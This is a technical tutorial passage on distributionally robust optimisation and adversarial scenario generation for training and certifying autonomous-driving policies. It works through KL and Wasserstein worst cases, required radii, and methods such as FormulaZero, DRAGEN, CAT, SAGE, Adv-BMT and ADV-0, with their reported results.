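An estimated crash rate is only as accurate as the traffic model behind it, and more simulation doesn't correct the model. Since nobody knows in which direction the model is wrong, distributionally robust optimisation guards against every distribution in a ball of chosen radius around the reference $\hat P$. If real traffic lies inside the ball, the policy's average loss on the road can't exceed its worst-case average over the ball. An engineer needs to know only that the total error is smaller than the radius, not which scenarios the model understates.

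KL balls and Wasserstein balls have very different worst cases, and in both a short calculation shows what the worst case is.

### The worst distribution in a KL ball

Choose a number $\tau > 0$, called the temperature, and reweight the reference so that scenarios with a high loss become more probable:

$$P_\tau(z) = \frac{\hat P(z)\,e^{\ell(\pi,z)/\tau}}{Z_\tau},\qquad Z_\tau = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\hat P}\big[e^{\ell(\pi,z)/\tau}\big].$$

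Putting $P_\tau$ into the definition of the KL divergence and rearranging gives, for every distribution $P$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(P,\hat P) + \tau\log Z_\tau - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(P,P_\tau).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term can only increase the right-hand side. If $P$ lies in the ball, the first term is at most $\tau r$. Every distribution in the ball therefore has an average loss of at most $\tau r + \tau\log Z_\tau$, whatever the temperature. The best of these bounds is exact:

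$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(P,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\tau>0}\Big\{\tau r + \tau\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]\Big\}.$$

The bound is exact because $P_\tau$ reaches it at the temperature where the divergence of $P_\tau$ from $\hat P$ equals $r$. If the radius is too large for any temperature to achieve this, the worst case is the worst scenario in the support. The search over all distributions therefore reduces to a search over one number, the temperature. This result is standard and appears in many fields. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) derives it for fine-tuning language models. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) uses it in a model of costly attention and calls the reweighting exponential tilting.

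Policy A, the brisk driver of the two-scenario world, has a loss of 0.5 in a cut-in and none in ordinary following. At a temperature of 0.4, the cut-in's weight grows by a factor of $e^{1.25}\approx 3.5$, and after normalisation its probability rises from 2% to 6.6%. At a temperature of 0.1, the factor is $e^5\approx 148$ and the probability rises to 75%. These temperatures correspond to radii of 0.035 and 2.4 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. Policy A is the best of the three policies up to a radius of 0.014 nats, B from there to about 3.05, and the very slow C beyond that. At a radius of $\log 50\approx 3.9$ or more, the ball contains every distribution over the two scenarios.

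When the temperature is fixed, the radius depends on the policy. At a temperature of 0.4, the cut-in's probability rises only to 2.4% for policy B, because B's two losses differ by just 0.08. A designer who sets one temperature for all policies therefore tests A under harsher traffic than B. Many methods fix the temperature because an adversary penalised for divergence is easier to handle than one with a hard limit. The penalised problem scores a policy by $\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[e^{\ell/\tau}]$, which gives large losses extra weight. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) notes that this is equivalent to expected exponential utility, an older way of modelling risk aversion.

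For continuous disturbances, the worst-case distribution can have a simple form. *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of $\mathcal{H}_2$ Synthesis* (2026) studies a control problem in which the reference disturbance is a zero-mean Gaussian and the worst case is another zero-mean Gaussian with a different covariance. In one dimension, if the disturbance $w$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and the loss is $w^2$, the worst case has variance $\sigma^2/(1-2\sigma^2/\tau)$. This variance grows without limit as the temperature $\tau$ falls towards $2\sigma^2$, where the formula breaks down. This breakdown doesn't occur when the loss is a crash indicator, because the indicator never exceeds 1.

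### What a small radius permits

A radius of 0.001 nats sounds strict, and for common events it is, since it lets the 2% cut-in rise only to about 2.7%. Rare events are another matter. Suppose the loss is a crash indicator and the policy crashes with probability $p = 10^{-6}$ under the reference. The worst crash probability $q$ in the ball solves

$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} = 0.001,$$

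which gives $q\approx 0.000226$, or 226 times the original. The KL divergence is an average over scenarios, so multiplying a tiny probability by a large factor hardly changes it. A designer who wants to allow no more than a doubling has to set the radius at about 0.0000004.

This is arguably a correct account of what the data support, since someone who knows the traffic model only to within a thousandth of a nat can't exclude a 226-fold error in the crash rate. But the resulting certificate is too weak to be much use, because it turns a crash rate of one in a million into a bound of 226 in a million, however well the policy drives.

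Other distance measures distribute the protection differently. The chi-square divergence, $\sum_z (P(z)-\hat P(z))^2/\hat P(z)$, punishes large relative increases more than KL does, while total variation ignores relative size altogether. The highest probabilities allowed at a radius of 0.001 are:

| Distance measure | Cut-in, 2% under the reference | Crash, 1 in a million under the reference |
|---|---|---|
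| Chi-square | 2.44% | 33 in a million |
| KL | 2.66% | 226 in a million |
| Total variation | 2.10% | 1,001 in a million |

Total variation is the strictest of the three measures for the cut-in and the loosest for the crash, so the choice of measure also determines which kind of error is guarded against. The rows don't show that one measure is better, because the same number means different things on different scales.

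At very small radii a simpler formula applies. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that the worst distribution then changes each scenario's weight in proportion to how far its loss lies above or below the average, and that the change grows with the square root of the radius. For KL it follows that

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(P,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+\sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(\ell)}.$$

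A designer who guards against a small radius thus minimises average loss plus a penalty for variability. Policy A's loss has a standard deviation of 0.07 and B's only 0.011, which is why B gains on A as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.001 nats, the formula puts A's worst-case average loss at 0.0131, close to the exact 0.0133. For the one-in-a-million crash, it predicts a 46-fold rise in probability instead of 226-fold, because the formula assumes small changes and the adversary's change to so rare an event is large.

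### Moving scenarios to new places

A KL adversary can only reweight scenarios that the reference already produces, which is a severe restriction when the reference is a finite sample. If a tester draws a million scenarios and the policy crashes in none of them, the worst crash probability over a KL ball around that sample is zero at every radius, because there is no crash to reweight. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) gives this restriction as a main reason to look beyond KL sets when a system will encounter situations missing from its data.

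A Wasserstein adversary can move probability to new scenarios and pays for the distance. Let $\gamma$ be a transport plan that turns $\hat P$ into $P$ at an average cost of at most $r$, and let $\lambda\ge 0$ be a price per unit of distance. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(z)] = \mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\ell(z)-\lambda d(z,\hat z)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[d(z,\hat z)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat z\sim\hat P}\Big[\max_z\{\ell(z)-\lambda d(z,\hat z)\}\Big]+\lambda r.$$

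The inequality holds because no plan can do better than to send every $\hat z$ to its own best destination. As with KL, the lowest of these bounds is exact under mild conditions on the loss, a theorem that Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, build on:

$$\max_{W_1(P,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_{\hat z\sim\hat P}\Big[\max_z\{\ell(z)-\lambda d(z,\hat z)\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

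The inner maximum runs over all scenarios, including those that the generator never produces. How far the adversary goes depends on $d$, which the designer has to choose because it can't be determined from traffic data. In the two-scenario world, with the cut-in at distance 10 from ordinary following and a radius of 0.5, the adversary gains 0.05 of loss per unit of distance and raises policy A's average loss to 0.035, as it did with total variation.

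A third scenario, a wrong-way driver, never occurs under the reference and gives A a loss of 1. If the designer places it at distance 50 from the other two scenarios, moving probability to it from ordinary following gains the adversary 0.02 per unit of distance, and the adversary leaves it at zero probability. If the designer places it at distance 15, with the road and policy unchanged, the gain is 0.067 and the adversary uses its whole budget on this move. Wrong-way drivers then make up 3.3% of traffic, and A's average loss is 0.043.

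This dependence can be useful because the cost function lets a designer express what makes two situations similar, as the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) points out. The survey also lists a badly specified cost among the reasons such methods fail.

The difference between the two balls is especially clear for rare crashes. The worst crash probability in a KL ball depends only on the radius and the original crash probability, while in a Wasserstein ball it also depends on how close the safe scenarios are to crashes. If every safe scenario lies at least a distance $D$ from the nearest crash, the adversary can move at most $r/D$ of probability into crashes. With $r=0.001$, that is at most 100 in a million if $D$ is 10, but up to 10,000 in a million if $D$ is 0.1. A policy that avoids crashes by a wide margin therefore gets a better certificate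 than one that avoids the same number narrowly.

The transport and reweighting adversaries sometimes agree. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, a tutorial by Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), gives a toy example with a bell-shaped distribution in the plane and a loss equal to the first coordinate. The transport adversary, which here is penalised for squared distance, shifts every point by the same amount in the direction of that coordinate. Exponential reweighting also shifts the distribution in that direction without changing its shape. The two adversaries differ once a finite sample replaces the distribution, because the transport adversary can move points past the most extreme one in the sample, while the reweighting adversary can only put more weight on it.

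### How large the radius must be

A guarantee for real traffic needs a ball that contains the real distribution. Suppose each of $N$ independently recorded scenarios consists of $d$ numbers within fixed limits, with $d$ at least 3. Chaouach and colleagues give a radius, proportional to $N^{-1/d}$, at which a Wasserstein ball around the recorded scenarios contains the real distribution with any chosen level of confidence.

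If $N$ points are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, each point represents $1/N$ of the volume, which is a small cube with sides of length $N^{-1/d}$. A typical location is about that far from the nearest recorded point, which explains the rate. With a million scenarios and three numbers per scenario, this length is 0.01. With ten numbers it is 0.25, and with a hundred it is 0.87. Halving the radius takes $2^d$ times as much data, or about a thousand times as much for ten numbers. The driver model of O'Kelly and colleagues had 404 numbers, for which a million recordings give a length of 0.97. A better proof cannot improve the rate, because the distance between any collection of $N$ points and a distribution that fills a region of the space is at least a constant multiple of $N^{-1/d}$.

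A certificate needs only a worst-case average at least as high as the policy's true average, so the ball doesn't strictly have to contain the true distribution. For a single fixed policy with a bounded loss, the average over $N$ recorded scenarios differs from the true average by roughly $N^{-1/2}$, however many numbers describe a scenario. Chaouach and colleagues cite work that follows similar reasoning and removes the dependence on $d$ by fitting the ambiguity set to the optimisation problem.

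Second, Chaouach and colleagues show how the designer can use structure in the scenarios. If a scenario consists of separate groups of numbers that vary independently, the designer can build a small ball for each group and allow only the distributions consistent with all of them. The radius then shrinks at the rate for the largest group. For twelve numbers in four independent groups of three, a million recordings give a radius of 0.01 instead of 0.32, ignoring constants. The radius is smaller because the groups can be recombined, so $N$ recordings supply $N^4$ combinations. Confidence falls slightly, since four balls that each contain their group's true distribution with 99% confidence all do so together with 96%.

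In traffic, speed, gap and weather are related, because drivers leave longer gaps at higher speeds and slow down in the rain. If a designer treats the three as independent, the true distribution may lie outside the set even with unlimited data. Independence is more plausible between, for example, a fault in one car's sensors and the mood of the driver in the next car.

This theory covers only the error from having a finite sample, not errors that all the recordings share. Whether a guarantee over generated scenarios also holds on the road is a separate question. The theory helps even less with KL, because a KL ball around a finite set of recordings never contains the true distribution if scenarios vary continuously. Almost every scenario on the road then differs at least slightly from all the recorded ones.

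In practice, designers often try several radii and keep the one that works best on data they have set aside. In a tutorial example with six investment funds, Cheng, Zhu and Xie fitted a generator to daily returns up to the end of 2024, optimised portfolios against transport adversaries of four strengths and tested the portfolios on later returns. The second-weakest adversary gave the best result. That ranking comes from the test returns, so the example shows that the strength matters but not how to set it in advance. Tuning the radius for crashes is harder still, because ordinary driving data contains hardly any crashes.

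### One choice per episode or one at every step

So far the adversary has chosen a distribution over whole scenarios, and everything about the other road users follows from that one choice. Much of the theory of robust control instead lets it choose again at each step. The setting is a Markov decision process, in which the world is in some state $s$, the policy picks an action $a$, and a probability law $p$ determines the next state. In a robust Markov decision process, the law is known only to belong to a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, and an adversary, usually called nature, picks the worst member. Working backwards from the end, the lowest worst-case loss from step $t$ onwards is

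$$V_t(s)=\min_a\;\max_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\Big\{c(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big]\Big\},$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the loss at that step.

This recursion is valid if the ambiguity set is rectangular, which means that nature may choose the law separately for each state, action and time. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) credits the result to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. A later and weaker condition, s-rectangularity, keeps the choices separate between states but allows the choices for different actions within a state to be linked. Chen and colleagues use it to reduce a distributionally robust problem to a series of one-step problems. Without some such condition, the worst law at one step depends on nature's choices at other steps,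 and the backward calculation fails.

The recursion is convenient, but it can make the worst case unrealistic. Suppose the ego vehicle overtakes a driver who may be timid or pushy. A timid driver brakes while the ego vehicle is still behind, and a pushy one accelerates once it has pulled in ahead. Each action adds 0.1 to the loss. If the driver's character is fixed for the whole episode, the worst case is 0.1. If it can change at every step, the driver can be timid first and pushy afterwards, and the worst case is 0.2. Few drivers change character while being overtaken, and a policy optimised for those who do will perform somewhat worse around everyone else. The recursion does suit uncertainty that is renewed from moment to moment, such as lapses of attention or gusts of wind.

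A radius set for each step also adds up over an episode. Take an episode of 160 steps in which the policy crashes with a probability of one in a million, spread evenly over the steps. If the adversary has a single KL budget of 0.001 nats for the episode, the crash probability can rise to 226 in a million. If it has 0.001 nats at every step, the total budget is 0.16 nats, because KL divergences add along a sequence of steps, and the crash probability can rise to about 18,000 in a million. Anyone comparing two robust policies therefore has to check whether their radii apply to steps or to episodes.

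### Racing against ten imagined opponents

*FormulaZero* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) applies a divergence ball to racing between one-tenth-scale model cars. Each car has to overtake without crashing and doesn't know how its opponent drives.

They first produced opponents by self-play. Each candidate driver had a neural network that proposed paths and a set of weights for choosing among them. Its score was its lap time in a simulated race against a copy of itself. They kept five populations of 160 candidates at different temperatures. They accepted almost any change to a candidate in the hottest population, but mainly changes that improved the lap time in the coldest, and good candidates could move to colder populations. After 100 rounds, they chose ten dissimilar candidates from the coldest population.

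During a race, the car maintains a belief, which is a probability for each of the ten prototypes, and updates it from the opponent's observed movements. For each candidate path, it computes the highest average cost over all beliefs within a chi-square radius $\rho$ of its own, then picks the path with the lowest such cost. To finish within a tenth of a second, it uses eight opponents drawn at random from its belief.

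| Radius $\rho$ | Time spent under half a second from a collision | Races won, fixed belief | Races won, updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 7.9% | 59.3% | 58.8% |
| 1.6 | 4.8% | 53.8% | 58.8% |
| 8 | 5.8% | 49.8% | 59.0% |

With a fixed belief, a larger radius made the car safer at first but also made it win fewer races. Updating the belief restored the wins because, once the car has identified its opponent, most of the eight draws are copies of the same prototype, and the worst case over them is close to the truth. But the collision figures all come from races with a fixed belief, so they don't show how much of the extra safety remains when the car updates its belief.

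The safety figures also stop improving beyond a radius of 1.6, although the differences there are within the margin of error. This may be because reweighting can add only so much caution. With eight equally weighted draws, putting all the weight on one gives a chi-square divergence of 7. A ball of radius 8 therefore contains every possible reweighting, so the car plans for the worst of the eight draws, and a larger radius would not make it more cautious.

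Sinha and colleagues then raced the car against two hand-designed opponents from outside the population. With an updated belief, the car won 68.3% of its races against the first opponent at the smallest radius and 71.7% at the largest. Against the second, it won 58.9% and 73.9%. Only the second difference is large relative to its error. The theory gives no reason to expect either, since a chi-square ball contains only mixtures of the ten prototypes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a car that stays unsure of its opponent copes better with surprises, but say that this needs testing on more opponents. On the real cars, identifying the opponent took about four times as many observations as in simulation.

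### Searching a generator's latent space

DRAGEN, from Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, uses a Wasserstein ball and gets its distance from a generative model. Ren and Majumdar applied it to robots that swing up a pendulum or grasp objects. An environment $E$, which corresponds to a scenario here, is a background image or the shape of an object. Changing such things pixel by pixel mostly produces noise, so they search among the short codes that a neural network learns for them. Each round has four steps:

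1. Train an autoencoder, which compresses each environment into a latent code $z$ (a short list of numbers) and reconstructs the environment from it.
2. Train a second network to predict the current policy's loss from the code, and limit how steeply its prediction can change, so that codes close together stand for environments of similar difficulty.
3. Start from the code $z_0$ of a known environment and climb the gradient of $\tilde C(z)-\lambda\lVert z-z_0\rVert$, where $\tilde C$ is the predicted loss.
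4. Decode the new codes into environments, add them to the training set and retrain the policy.

The third step is the inner maximisation of the Wasserstein dual, with distance in the latent space as the cost $d$. The limit on steepness partly answers the question of where $d$ should come from, because it ties distance to what matters for the task. This effect was visible in the images, where early rounds changed colours as well as shapes, but later rounds, once the policy had learned to ignore colour, changed mainly shape and position.

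In one pendulum test, the training images showed a coloured landmark, and the test images showed it moved or resized. DRAGEN's reward on the four kinds of test image was 0.43, 0.58, 0.76 and 0.74, against 0.36, 0.52, 0.71 and 0.68 for the best alternative in each. On the original images it did slightly worse than plain training, with 0.86 against 0.89, as is expected of robust methods. In a test with handwritten digits as backgrounds, removing the limit on steepness lowered the reward for all seven digits. On a real robot arm with 40 household objects, three DRAGEN policies grasped 39, 39 and 38 of them. Three policies trained on randomly assembled shapes grasped 36 each, and three trained without any added objects grasped 34, 34 and 33. The evidence from so few policies and objects is modest, but every DRAGEN policy grasped more objects than any of the others.

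DRAGEN is best seen as a training method inspired by distributionally robust optimisation, because it departs from the theory in ways that matter for a guarantee. Its bound applies to the predicted loss, because the true loss comes from a simulator without usable gradients. The generated environments join the reference, so the centre of the ball moves in every round, and after 30 rounds the policy has no certificate for a stated radius around the original data. Ren and Majumdar also stopped the gradient ascent when the predicted loss had risen by 20% of its range, because they found the number of steps hard to tune.

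### Ambiguity sets made of generators

More recent work replaces single moved points with whole generators. In DRAGEN each adversarial environment needs its own gradient climb. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, instead train a neural network $T$ that takes any reference scenario and returns its worst-case version. The policy and the map improve together, on the objective

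$$\min_\theta\max_T\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat P}\Big[\ell(\theta,T(x))-\frac{1}{2\kappa}\lVert T(x)-x\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and a larger $\kappa$ lets the adversary go further. After training, the network can produce worst-case versions of scenarios it has never seen. When $\kappa$ is small, each point has a single best destination and finding it is easy. When $\kappa$ is large there may be several, and the convergence theorem then promises only a stationary point, where small changes to the policy or the map bring no first-order gain. The adversary's result at such a point is only a lower bound on the worst case. The theory also leaves out the error from having a finite sample, and the experiments used synthetic data and small images.

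Wen and Yang define the ambiguity set by the generator's own training loss. A diffusion model with parameters $\theta$ has a denoising loss $J(\theta)$, which measures how badly it removes noise from the reference data. Their set contains every distribution $P_\theta$ that the network can produce with $J(\theta)\le\epsilon$. They search for the worst member by treating the generator as a policy rewarded for producing scenarios with a high decision loss, with a multiplier that raises the penalty whenever $J$ exceeds $\epsilon$. They argue that the usual simplifications of Wasserstein sets admit many invalid samples and so lead to overcautious decisions, and they include DRAGEN in this criticism. *3D-Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of set to train forecasting models that inform later decisions.

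The set is based on a bound on $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P,P_\theta)$, which reverses the order of the distributions in the KL ball above. The usual order forbids any scenario outside the reference's support. The reversed order lets the adversary add such scenarios, but forbids it to drop any that the reference contains. The divergence doesn't limit what the new scenarios are. If the adversary moves a share $\alpha$ of the probability to scenarios that the reference never produces, the reversed divergence is $-\log(1-\alpha)$, whether those scenarios are slightly tighter cut-ins or cars falling from the sky. A radius of 0.05 nats allows a share of 4.9%.

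Any realism in the added scenarios therefore comes from the network, which has learned from real data and produces some distortions more easily than others. This may work well, and Wen and Yang report better results than earlier robust methods on new data in forecasting and image classification. But the set is then hard to state in a certificate. The bound on the divergence contains a constant that depends on the entropy of the unknown true distribution, so the radius cannot be calculated from $\epsilon$ alone. Two networks with the same $\epsilon$ may also allow quite different traffic.

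## Training against generated adversarial traffic

Adversarial training chooses its scenarios during training, unlike distributionally robust methods, which fix a set of distributions before training starts. A program searches for traffic in which the current policy does badly, the policy trains on that traffic, and the program then searches again using the improved policy.

The argument for repeating the search is that scenarios stop being hard as the policy improves. Suppose a policy crashes whenever another car cuts in with a gap under 15 metres, and 2% of a generator's draws contain such a cut-in. An adversary that draws 32 paths for the other car and picks the most dangerous has a 48% chance of finding a crash. After some training, the policy copes with every gap above 7 metres, and only 0.05% of draws are tighter than that. The same adversary now finds a crash 1.6% of the time. A list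 of crashes saved at the start is no better, because the policy now handles nearly all of them. An adversary therefore has to search against the current policy and, because the remaining failures are rarer under the traffic prior, eventually change the generator too.

### Recorded traffic turned into collisions

CAT, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, targets the current policy but does not change the generator. It starts from 500 recorded scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of real urban driving, and runs them in the lightweight simulator MetaDrive. CAT keeps the first second of each nine-second scene and rewrites the other eight for one car that the dataset marks as interacting with the ego vehicle.

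1. DenseTNT, a network trained to predict traffic, proposes 32 future paths for that car and gives each a probability.
2. CAT looks up the ego vehicle's five most recent runs in the same scene.
3. It checks each proposed path against each stored run for an overlap between the two vehicles.
4. It gives the attacking car the path with the highest score.

The score of path $i$ is

$$s_i = p_i\sum_{j=1}^{5} q_j\,0.99^{\,k_{ij}},$$

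where $p_i$ is DenseTNT's probability for the path, $q_j$ is the policy's probability of producing run $j$, and $k_{ij}$ is the first time step at which the two overlap. If they never overlap, the term is zero. With ten steps a second, a collision after one second counts for 0.90 and one after seven seconds for 0.49, because predictions become less reliable with time. Suppose the five runs are equally probable. A gentle merge with probability 0.10 that hits one of them then scores lower than a sharp cut-in with probability 0.03 that hits all five at the same moment. By Bayes' theorem, the score is roughly proportional to the probability of the path given that a collision happens, so CAT looks for the likeliest collision rather than the most violent one.

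The search takes about three seconds per scene. STRIVE, an earlier generator that optimises each scene separately, takes two and a half minutes, which is too slow for training over thousands of episodes.

Zhang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 400 scenes in four kinds of traffic and tested them on the other 100. The program computed the fixed attacks once, before training, to target the ego vehicle's recorded path. The rule-based attacker bent the other car's path into the ego vehicle's.

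| Training traffic | Route completed, log replay | Crashes, log replay | Route completed, CAT traffic | Crashes, CAT traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 72.9% | 19.9% | 63.5% | 43.3% |
| Rule-based attacks | 62.4% | 15.6% | 56.7% | 30.3% |
| Fixed attacks | 68.9% | 17.2% | 63.5% | 37.0% |
| Adaptive attacks (CAT) | 72.5% | 13.4% | 67.6% | 28.2% |

Training against adaptive attacks worked better than training against fixed ones in both tests. The log-replay result is more convincing, because CAT generated the scenarios for the other test as well as for training.

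### Adjusting the strength of the attack

CAT has only one setting, and some of its attacks are physically odd, such as cars that spin on the spot. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) present SAGE, a generator whose aggressiveness the user can adjust, in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*. They fine-tuned two copies of DenseTNT by preference learning, which trains a network on pairs of outputs to make the better one more probable. A path that leaves the road or crosses a solid line always ranks below one that does neither. Between two legal paths, the aggressive copy learned to favour danger over realism, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the realistic copy learned with the weights reversed.

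SAGE then mixes the two networks' parameters:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}.$$

Averaging the parameters of two networks usually produces a network that performs badly, but it works here because both copies started from the same trained network and their parameters changed only slightly. Against a policy trained on log replay, SAGE caused a collision in 11% of scenes at its mildest setting, 14% at the halfway setting and 28% at its most aggressive, so most of the increase came in the second half of the range.

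During training, $\lambda$ rises steadily, and the share of episodes with an attack goes from 10% to 90% by the halfway point, so the policy meets mostly ordinary traffic at first. Nie and colleagues trained on 300 scenes and tested on 70, using SAGE's strongest attacks. The SAGE-trained policy crashed in 31% of the test scenes, compared with 37% for one trained with CAT and 44% for one trained on log replay. It also completed more of its routes, 69% compared with 58% and 62% respectively. These figures don't separate the benefit of more realistic attacks from that of the gradual build-up, and the test again favours the policy trained with the same generator.

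### Working backwards from a crash

*Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) chooses a collision first and then works out how the attacking car got there. It inserts a new car into a recorded scene, picks the time and angle of impact at random, and sets the car's speed by adding a random offset to the ego vehicle's. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then predicts the car's movements backwards to the start of the scene in half-second steps, choosing each from 1,089 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. Finally, simple rules reject cars that mostly sit waiting for the ego vehicle or turn too sharply.

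This produces a wide range of collisions from one recording, including collisions before a junction, inside it and after the turn. In one test, every scene that Adv-BMT produced contained a collision, compared with 47% for CAT. This is to be expected because Adv-BMT starts from the collision, and it holds only if the ego vehicle follows the path that the program assumed. However, 39% of Adv-BMT's attackers in the same test also hit another vehicle, compared with 27% of CAT's.

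Liu and colleagues paired each of 500 recorded scenes with one collision scene and trained eight policies per method. They first used fixed attacks and then attacks that adapted to the policy's recent runs.

| Training traffic | Crashes in recorded scenes | Crashes in Adv-BMT scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes only | 14% | 30% |
| CAT, fixed | 14% | 29% |
| Adv-BMT, fixed | 11% | 25% |
| CAT, adaptive | 10% | 22% |
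| Adv-BMT, adaptive | 9% | 22% |

Adv-BMT outperforms CAT when the attacks are fixed, perhaps because its collisions are more varied. When the attacks adapt, the two methods perform almost equally, even in Adv-BMT's own scenes. In this comparison, keeping the attacks up to date mattered more than the choice of generator. Making CAT adaptive lowered the crash rate in Adv-BMT's scenes by seven percentage points, while replacing fixed CAT with fixed Adv-BMT lowered it by four.

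### ADV-0: a game over the policy's return

ADV-0, which first appeared in March 2026 and in a revised version that November, uses the same dataset, simulator and prediction network as CAT. It differs in how it ranks attacks and in retraining the generator as the policy improves. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* describes training as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses:

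$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G_\psi(\cdot\mid X)}\big[J(\pi_\theta, Y)\big].$$

Here $X$ is a recorded scene, $Y$ is the attacking car's path, $G_\psi$ is the generator with parameters $\psi$, and $J$ is the policy's return. To keep the attacks realistic, ADV-0 adds a penalty, with weight $\tau$, for KL divergence from a frozen copy $G_{\text{ref}}$ of the original network. The ideal attacker is then

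$$G^*(Y\mid X) = \frac{1}{Z(X)}\,G_{\text{ref}}(Y\mid X)\,e^{-J(\pi_\theta,Y)/\tau}.$$

This is the exponential reweighting that gives the worst case in a KL ball, with minus the return as the loss. Nobody can draw from it directly, because $Z(X)$ is an average over every possible path. ADV-0 approximates it with a loop:

1. For a batch of scenes, the current generator draws 32 paths for the attacking car.
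2. The program estimates the policy's return against each path.
3. It sorts paths into pairs and updates the generator to make the more damaging path in each pair more probable.
4. With the generator now fixed, the program takes a new scene, draws 32 paths and selects one at random, strongly favouring those with a low estimated return.
5. The policy drives through the scene in full simulation, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates it.
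6. The new run joins the store of recent runs, and after a set number of steps the loop returns to the generator.

#### Scoring an attack

The return is roughly the distance covered in metres, plus 10 for reaching the destination and minus 10 for crashing or leaving the road. On a 60-metre route, an attack that causes a crash after 50 metres gives a return of 40, while one that boxes the car in after 20 metres without touching it gives a return of 20. CAT's score would rank the crash higher, whereas a score based on return would rank the blockade higher. With the return-based score, the attacker and the policy have exactly opposed goals, and the policy can learn from failures other than collisions.

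The program estimates the return by laying each candidate path over the policy's five most recent runs. Those runs are fixed, so a candidate can lower the estimate only by overlapping one of them, and it lowers it most by doing so early, before the ego vehicle has travelled far. The estimate is therefore closer to CAT's score than the theory implies, but it still leads to different attacks. In full simulation, attacks chosen only for collisions caused a crash in 57% of cases and some other failure in 8%. Attacks chosen for low estimated return caused crashes in 51% and other failures in 21%, and the policy's average return was 4.7 points lower. This may be because a car placed early in the ego vehicle's path often makes it stop, even when the two don't collide.

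#### Choosing among the candidates

Step 4 uses a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities:

$$\Pr(Y_k) = \frac{e^{-\hat J(Y_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{32} e^{-\hat J(Y_m)/\tau}},$$

where $\hat J$ is the estimated return. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the program always takes the most damaging candidate, and at a high $\tau$ it chooses almost evenly. Of the temperatures tested, 0.1 gave the best policies. Always taking the worst candidate gave weaker ones, probably because the attacks overwhelmed the policy early in training, and a temperature of 5 made the attacks too mild to be useful.

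Whether a temperature is low depends on the scale of the returns. If the returns enter the formula unscaled, a temperature of 0.1 makes a candidate about 22,000 times less probable for every extra point of return. Most of the variety in training would then come from the 32 new draws and from ties between candidates, and very little from the softmax.

#### Updating the generator

Direct preference optimisation, a method developed for language models, avoids the unknown $Z(X)$. Taking logarithms in the formula for the ideal attacker and comparing two paths in the same scene gives

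$$J(Y_l)-J(Y_w) = \tau\left[\log\frac{G^*(Y_w\mid X)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_w\mid X)}-\log\frac{G^*(Y_l\mid X)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_l\mid X)}\right],$$

because $Z(X)$ is the same for both and cancels. Here $Y_w$ is the more damaging path and $Y_l$ the less damaging one. ADV-0 puts its own generator in place of $G^*$, calls the right-hand side $\Delta_\psi$, and minimises

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta_\psi}}.$$

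This loss falls when the damaging path becomes more probable, relative to the frozen copy, than the other path. A pair enters training only if the estimated returns differ by more than 5 points and the paths lie more than 2 metres apart. Without these filters, the generator would learn from estimation errors and from nearly identical paths.

The frozen copy holds the generator near the traffic prior less firmly than the KL penalty does in the theory. The program always labels the path with the lower estimated return as the winner, so the loss can keep falling as $\Delta_\psi$ grows, and it doesn't confine the generator to a fixed radius around the prior. Further increases in $\Delta_\psi$ reduce the loss by smaller amounts, which slows the generator's drift from the prior but doesn't stop it.

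### How often the attacks succeed

To test the attackers, the program records the ego vehicle's run in log replay, then plans an attack on that run and simulates the scene again. In this test, ADV-0 always uses the candidate with the lowest estimated return. The trained policy learned only from log replay, using the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. The heuristic attacker is the rule-based one from the CAT experiments.

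| Attacker | Collisions, trained policy | Average return, trained policy | Collisions, Intelligent Driver Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (log replay) | 16.8% | 51.7 | 19.0% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 42.3 | 43.1% |
| ADV-0 | 40.7% | 39.1 | 45.8% |
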